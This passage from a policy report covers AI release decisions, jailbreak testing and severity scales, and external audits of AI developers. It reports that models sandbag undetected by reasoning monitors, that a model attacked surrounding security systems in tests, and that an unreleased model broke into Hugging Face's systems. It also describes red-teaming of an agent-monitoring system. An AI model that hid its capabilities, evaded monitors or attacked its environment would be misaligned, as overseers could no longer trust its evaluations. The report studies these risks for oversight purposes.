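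A provider breaks the ban if the purpose of its app is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if a system it provides for other purposes produces the material in a foreseeable and reproducible way, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material. Criminal law has to deal with private users, such as a pupil who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph.

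While the ban was still a proposal, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that it should cover only systems without adequate safeguards and warned of side effects for open-source AI. The final text largely follows this approach. Under its recitals, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how a provider releases its system. The recitals leave unclear whether deleting a filter from an open program counts as a "significant technical modification".

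The ban gives providers a strong reason to test before release. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider would struggle to demonstrate this without a record of attempts and failures. For adult images, testers can lawfully work with volunteers who have given explicit consent.

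British law creates a similar incentive. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

### Labelling or assessment before release

Apart from these bans and China's rules on deep synthesis, governments mostly regulate synthetic media through labels, takedown duties and criminal law. One reason is that no test of a model can show whether the people depicted consented. A realism test would also flag nearly every good video generator, including those that film studios use. Requiring officials to approve each image tool before release would give them a power over lawful expression that a rule against specific content does not.

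Many of these tools are small, and offenders adapt them after release. The IWF found one web page with links to models that offenders had adapted to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. AISI accepts that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models.

But labels help least where the harm is greatest, as with sexual images of real people. A parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone sees no label. Takedowns also come late. British law now requires online services to have systems for removing intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, but others can save copies before then.

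The arguments against assessing models before release mostly concern tests of capability. They are much weaker against testing safeguards, which takes far less time than a persuasion trial with thousands of people and can show a provider what to fix before anyone gets hurt. The EU has in effect accepted the case for testing safeguards on sexual images, though it has left the testing to providers. Article 5 has no equivalent ban on voice-cloning services that fail to check for consent, although testers could measure that failure just as easily.

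## From test results to a release decision

Developers need more than test scores to decide whether to release a model. In most safety frameworks, the company sets a capability threshold in advance, and a model that reaches it needs certain safeguards. Staff then test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and take the result to someone with the authority to refuse release. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date can easily persuade itself that the latest score is acceptable.

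### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. "High" covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. "Critical" covers models that can exploit unknown flaws unaided, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. At that level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

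OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Six months later, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. An unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test, which gave the company another reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

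The threshold was more than a year old by then, but in 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards standard for the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. In mid-August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore worked out what safeguards Astra needed while preparing to launch it, which partly defeats the purpose of having a threshold. The threshold still had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections.

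### Testing the safeguards

Under its framework, OpenAI writes a report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. For misuse, the company can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring stops offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim needs its own test, such as attacking the model, measuring how many offenders the monitoring catches and how quickly, or trying to open new accounts after a ban.

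OpenAI has stopped rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model that refuses plainly worded test questions will score low, but an attacker would word the questions differently.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the attacker models that wrote its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts were told to beat earlier GPT models. However, half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, and these are a fairer test of its resistance to new attacks.

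Refusal is only one layer of protection. Suppose the model wrongly helps with 8.5% of harmful requests, and a separate classifier misses 5% of those:

0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

About 40 in every 10,000 harmful requests would then get past both layers. But this multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, might defeat both at once, and the figure could be as high as 850 in every 10,000.

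Testers therefore also measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, although AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards within six hours in April 2026. With Fable 5, it took hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. A few days of expert work would not deter a well-funded attacker, so a developer also has to show that it can detect and repair jailbreaks quickly.

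OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not put a number on the risk it will accept. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that closed one hospital for a month would fall far below this threshold.

### Who can say no

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage by misaligned AI, but none for cyber capability. Yet cyber capability was the reason for Anthropic's most cautious releases of the year. The company appears to have restricted its Mythos models on its own judgement, without a published threshold requiring it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework does have a cyber threshold, defined by the harm that could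 follow, whereas OpenAI's is defined by what the model can do.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | None | High and Critical | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| What crossing it requires | Not applicable | Safeguards before release, and at Critical also during development | A reasoned case that the model is safe enough, before general release |
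| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | An internal governance body |
| Role of the board | Must approve if marginal risk plays a major part | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | Not part of the routine review |

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. At Anthropic, two executives make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of it afterwards. The person best placed to refuse a release is therefore usually the chief executive, who also has to bring in revenue and keep up with competitors.

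As another check, Anthropic must show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Governments have no veto under any of these frameworks, but Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable future models.

### Full, filtered, vetted or no release

A developer can give everyone the whole model, give everyone a filtered version, give the whole model only to vetted users, or keep it in-house. Anthropic used two of these at once in June 2026, with Fable 5 as the filtered version and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block:

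| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Blocks for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allows many, but blocks a large share as a precaution |
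| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allows, apart from false alarms |

The second row shows why a filter is not enough. A security consultant testing a bank with its permission and a criminal attacking the same bank may send identical requests, and a classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish them. Anthropic plans to keep blocking such work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Its 2024 vetting plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), had two criteria, the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use.

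Filtering burdens legitimate users. Anthropic made Fable 5 block more borderline requests than its earlier models did, so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the system switched him to an older model. Vetting also excludes legitimate users, especially volunteers who maintain important software but have no employer to vouch for them. It also depends on the partners' security, because someone who steals a vetted user's password gets the unfiltered model.

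A developer can also loosen its restrictions in stages, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. OpenAI released Astra to the public straight away, but the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for such work, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

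Keeping a model in-house avoids misuse by customers, but the model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. At the other extreme, a developer can publish the weights. OpenAI's framework treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment.

### The argument from marginal risk

Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, is small because attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. This argument is convincing when the alternative is an open-weight model that anyone can run without safeguards, but much less so when it is a rival's closed model, whose safeguards may keep most attackers out.

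The argument can also be true of every release while the overall risk rises. Suppose five developers release equally capable models one after another, and each model has a 10% chance in any month of an unrepaired jailbreak that exposes its full capability. If these chances are independent, the probability that attackers can use at least one of the models is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The first release adds 10 percentage points, the second 9, the third 8.1, the fourth 7.3 and the fifth 6.6. After five releases, the risk is about four times what it was after one, even though each developer after the first can truthfully say that it added less risk than the one before.

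Capability can rise gradually in the same way. If each new model is only 5% better than the best rival on some measure, 20 releases in a row make the best model 2.65 times as good. A fixed baseline would reveal this. OpenAI uses one to decide which kinds of risk to track, asking whether an attacker could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021. Fable 5's classifiers use a moving baseline for requests to find flaws. They are meant to block only what other widely available models can't do, so Anthropic can allow more as those models improve.

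Both companies limit their use of the argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but it must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing them will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's, which is a weak condition if the rival has almost none. Anthropic must report the absolute risk of its models even when their marginal risk is small.

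Anthropic's policy has moved towards this kind of reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicts that some readers will be upset but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

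Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little if the others carried on. But if every competitor reasons the same way, nobody will pause. Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. These promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so strong cyber capability alone would not trigger them.

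### Grading a jailbreak

Developers also need to decide how serious a jailbreak is, both before release and when someone reports one later. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Fable 5 and had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

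Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, became public in December 2021, and Anthropic uses it to show how the date changes the result. Suppose a researcher spends months developing a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw, then reports the jailbreak in confidence. It works only on this flaw and succeeds at the first attempt.

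| Criterion | If found just before disclosure in 2021 | If found now |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools | High, because no other tool could find the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on | Zero, because it works on a single flaw | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn into an attack | High, because it works at the first attempt | Not needed |
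| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Zero, because only the researcher and the developer know it | Not needed |
| Result | A middling total, which assessors can raise | CJS-0 |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the process. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They would have good reason to raise the 2021 result, because one critical flaw in software that millions of computers run can cause great harm even if the technique is narrow. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Anthropic's example of a jailbreak at the top of the scale, CJS-4, in which a publicly shared prompt disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

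Like the marginal-risk argument, the scale uses a moving baseline. A jailbreak becomes less "severe" once a rival releases a model that can do the same thing, even though attackers are then better equipped. The scale also does not account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

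The draft jailbreak scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that organisations relied on those scores for years to decide what to patch first, although the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. It also argues that an independent standards body should take over the jailbreak scale, because companies should not control the grading of their own products' failures. Independent grading would help most in a dispute with a government, when the company has the strongest motive to give a low score.

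### Low scores from models that suspect a test

All these decisions depend on test results, but Bengio and colleagues noted that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI acknowledges that this ability limits what its alignment evaluations of Astra can show. Such evaluations examine how a model tends to behave, so a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass and then misbehave in use.

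A model can suspect that it is being tested without gaming the test. OpenAI's system card for Astra distinguishes between reasoning about how a grader will judge an answer and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. But suspicion alone makes good behaviour harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved or may be better at recognising a trap. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

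The main worry in a capability test is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). OpenAI has since found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so undetected by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra reveals less incriminating information in that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A developer that sees no sign of sandbagging therefore has less reason for confidence than a year earlier.

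A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before testing, assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. The test misses the skill in 10% of models that have it, and models without it always score low. After a low score, the chance that the model has the skill is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

Now suppose a model with the skill would hide it half the time. The test would then miss it in 55% of cases (50% through hiding, plus a tenth of the other half), and the chance after a low score would be

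(0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7) ≈ 19%

The first result might justify a full release, but the second probably would not. Nobody knows how often models hide their abilities, and the rate may be close to zero. High scores are less affected because a model can't fake a working exploit, although it can cheat. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

Assessors can look for sandbagging by training the model further on similar tasks, which may bring out a hidden skill, or by comparing its score with its results in ordinary programming. A model that writes excellent software but fails simple security puzzles deserves a closer look. If doubt remains, OpenAI's framework allows testers to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do without sandbagging. Anthropic had a similar problem when it became increasingly hard to rule out that its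 models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold. A developer that can't trust a low score for cyber capability can take the same approach and choose safeguards that would be strong enough if the score were wrong.

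## External audit: access, independence and the right to publish

Developers choose their own tests and safeguards and then judge whether these are good enough, so everyone else needs a way to check. Outsiders can learn a good deal by testing a finished product, but they can't tell from this whether the company tested the version it sold, left out unfavorable results or overruled its own safety staff.

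### Tests, reviews and audits

"Audit" can mean several kinds of outside check. The simplest is a capability test, such as those AISI runs on its cyber ranges, where the tester needs little more than the model. METR, a California-based nonprofit, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

A reviewer of a company's claims also needs documents to check whether the company followed its own safety framework, or whether its evidence supports its conclusions. For example, if the company promised in its framework to test a model before any internal use, the reviewer can compare the date of the tests with the date employees first used the model.

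METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no", problems that a capability test would not have revealed.

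A full audit covers a company's security, its internal use of AI and how its executives make decisions, as well as its models. One reason for this scope, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Few outside checks so far count as audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had not intended to claim "to have audited anything".

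### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for full audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit needs both because a company could make only true claims and still have poor practices. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

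Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. The plan applies to models no more than a year behind the best, and mainly to those with closed weights.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence it gives | Status in January 2026 |
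|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The system's properties are as described, if the company's information is right | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a wider look at the company | Conclusions cover company-level risks and rest less on the company's word | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
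| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions remain unchecked | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with checks that can withstand deliberate deception | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, for example, an auditor might read a company's record of its jailbreak tests and check that it makes sense. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the testers and examine the original logs. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had not forged the logs, which is much harder when the company owns every computer involved.

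Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. The recommendations on demand for audits therefore deserve some scrutiny, but this interest hardly affects the scale itself, which shows the limits of the organisations' current work.

### How an audit proceeds

The company and the auditor first agree on the scope of the audit, ideally as a list of claims to check. Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI, including one about whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. If the scope is written down, readers can see what the audit didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope when they find something unexpected.

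For a pilot review of Anthropic (METR, 2025), the company gave METR existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and let it interview key employees. Existing documents are probably the hardest of these to tailor to an audit, while interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (their unedited written reasoning).

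The auditor then tests the model. The company should not see the tests in advance, because it could train the model to pass them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, keeps prompts in reserve so that it can replace the ones in use. Google DeepMind researchers have described an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, which they expect to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests.

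The company has a right of reply before publication so that it can correct factual mistakes, but it could also use this to talk the auditor out of an unwelcome conclusion. When METR reviewed the February report, it addressed this risk by publishing both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences.

The company may also ask for redactions, and a good auditor reports on whether they were justified. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, but agreed that disclosure in each case would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Brundage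 and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full one to the board and, in some cases, regulators.

A new model or a changed filter can make a finding out of date within days, so follow-up matters. Under the AVERI-led plan, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they changed. A new release or a serious incident would lead to another review. Auditors can also check whether the company fixed the problems they found. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

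### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer announces that testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, much as Anthropic did for Fable 5. To confirm this, an auditor would need:

- the developer's definition of "universal", with the list of harmful tasks a jailbreak had to unlock;
- records of who the testers were, what they earned for a success and how the developer counted their hours;
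- the exact version of the model and classifiers they attacked, and proof that customers received the same one;
- the testing rules, including whether the developer closed accounts that looked suspicious;
- every report the testers filed, including partial jailbreaks and any that the developer decided not to count;
- the results of other testing campaigns that the announcement left out;
- enough access to attack the system independently for a few days.

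Almost everything an external auditor needs is inside the company. It is especially easy to test the wrong version of a model, because developers often repair safeguards until the last moment. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

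Even if the auditor confirms every word, the claim has limited value as evidence of safety. Suppose equally skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000λ). Setting this to 5%, as in the calculation for failed cyberattacks, gives the highest rate that still fits the result:

e^(−1000λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / 1000 ≈ 0.003 per hour

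At a rate of one jailbreak every 334 hours, another 1,000 hours of the same work would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and attackers around the world could put in that many hours in a day. An auditor should therefore report both whether a claim is true and what it implies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026 both companies' chief executives promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that a METR team had started to receive it. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives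 its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project. The table combines these accounts with the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

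| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | People OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many test records | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Limits on what it can publish | No veto by Anthropic | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
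| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense while engineers repair a flaw that attackers could use, but it could also keep unfavorable findings from the public until after a launch.

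The term barring Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most restrictive in the table. If another unreleased model broke into a company's systems, as in the Hugging Face case, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The full report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

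Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point, describing its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

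Goodfire has the role furthest from an audit. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Most of these projects examine whether models misbehave on their own or speed up AI research. Accenture's work at Anthropic will include tests of safeguards, and Transluce will look at how OpenAI tests for manipulation by its models. But none of the announced projects centres on whether a customer could use a model to attack a network, sway an election or clone a voice.

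### What METR found and what Anthropic withheld

METR's work at Anthropic shows what deep access can add. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report.

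The difference mattered because a twofold speed-up was the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the company was to the threshold.

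Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff made their own estimate after eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

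The public can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

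In METR's earlier study of four companies, redactions mostly did not affect the conclusions. More access may therefore lead to more redaction, because the evidence that reveals most about a company's progress is also most useful to its rivals. Anthropic's reason is credible, and readers can use METR's statement to judge how much to discount the report. But they have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

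### What the law requires

The EU has the clearest requirement for providers to use external evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not specify who must conduct the evaluations. Signatories to the code of practice must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves.

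The code has two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process. It can also go ahead without them if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few qualified evaluators are available, so the second exception could excuse many companies. The duty to use outside evaluators covers tests of models rather than the company's wider practices, so it is much narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. The Commission can also appoint independent experts for its own evaluations under Article 92.

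In the United States, several companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge has no statutory force. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, and the RAISE Act will do the same, so a company that uses none can comply by saying so.

No US state appears to have a law in force yet that requires audits of frontier models. California enacted further laws on AI auditing in 2026, but its statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. New York's requirement for state-licensed auditors is still a proposal.

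### Payment, scarcity, leaks and false reassurance

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI.

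An auditor that refuses payment can still have other ties to the company it audits. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes. The examiners who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic compares METR's team, have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay.

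Financial audit has faced the same problem for much longer. Companies pay their own auditors, and Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made an independent committee of each listed company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

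An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides evidence that such rules work. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to polluting factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. A two-person exercise can find weaknesses in a monitoring system, but it can't keep up with a company that releases a new model every few weeks. More funding is becoming available. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. But an investment that large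 gives Accenture a strong commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses. Having auditors work on the company's premises and devices, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, reduces this risk. It also makes it easier for the company to see what the auditors are looking at.

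The last objection is that an audit can make people trust a company more than the evidence warrants. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is strong for the subjects METR and Apollo Research are studying, but weaker for cyber capability and for safeguards on images and voices, where an auditor can rerun an attack or count the prohibited requests that get through.

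Even auditors in a mature profession can miss a fraud when they rely on the client's paperwork. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's summary of its test logs runs a similar risk, so a published audit should include both its conclusion and its assurance level.

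## Reporting incidents: what counts, to whom and how fast

Auditors examine a company at particular times and mostly check what they agreed to check. If an AI agent attacks someone else's server between audits, the developer or the victim usually finds out first, and officials learn of it only if someone tells them.

How quickly people need to know about an incident depends on what they will do with the information. A victim who has to change stolen passwords needs a few facts within hours, even if some turn out to be wrong. Other developers can wait weeks for a careful explanation of the cause that helps them avoid the same failure. A regulator considering a fine needs evidence, such as unaltered logs.

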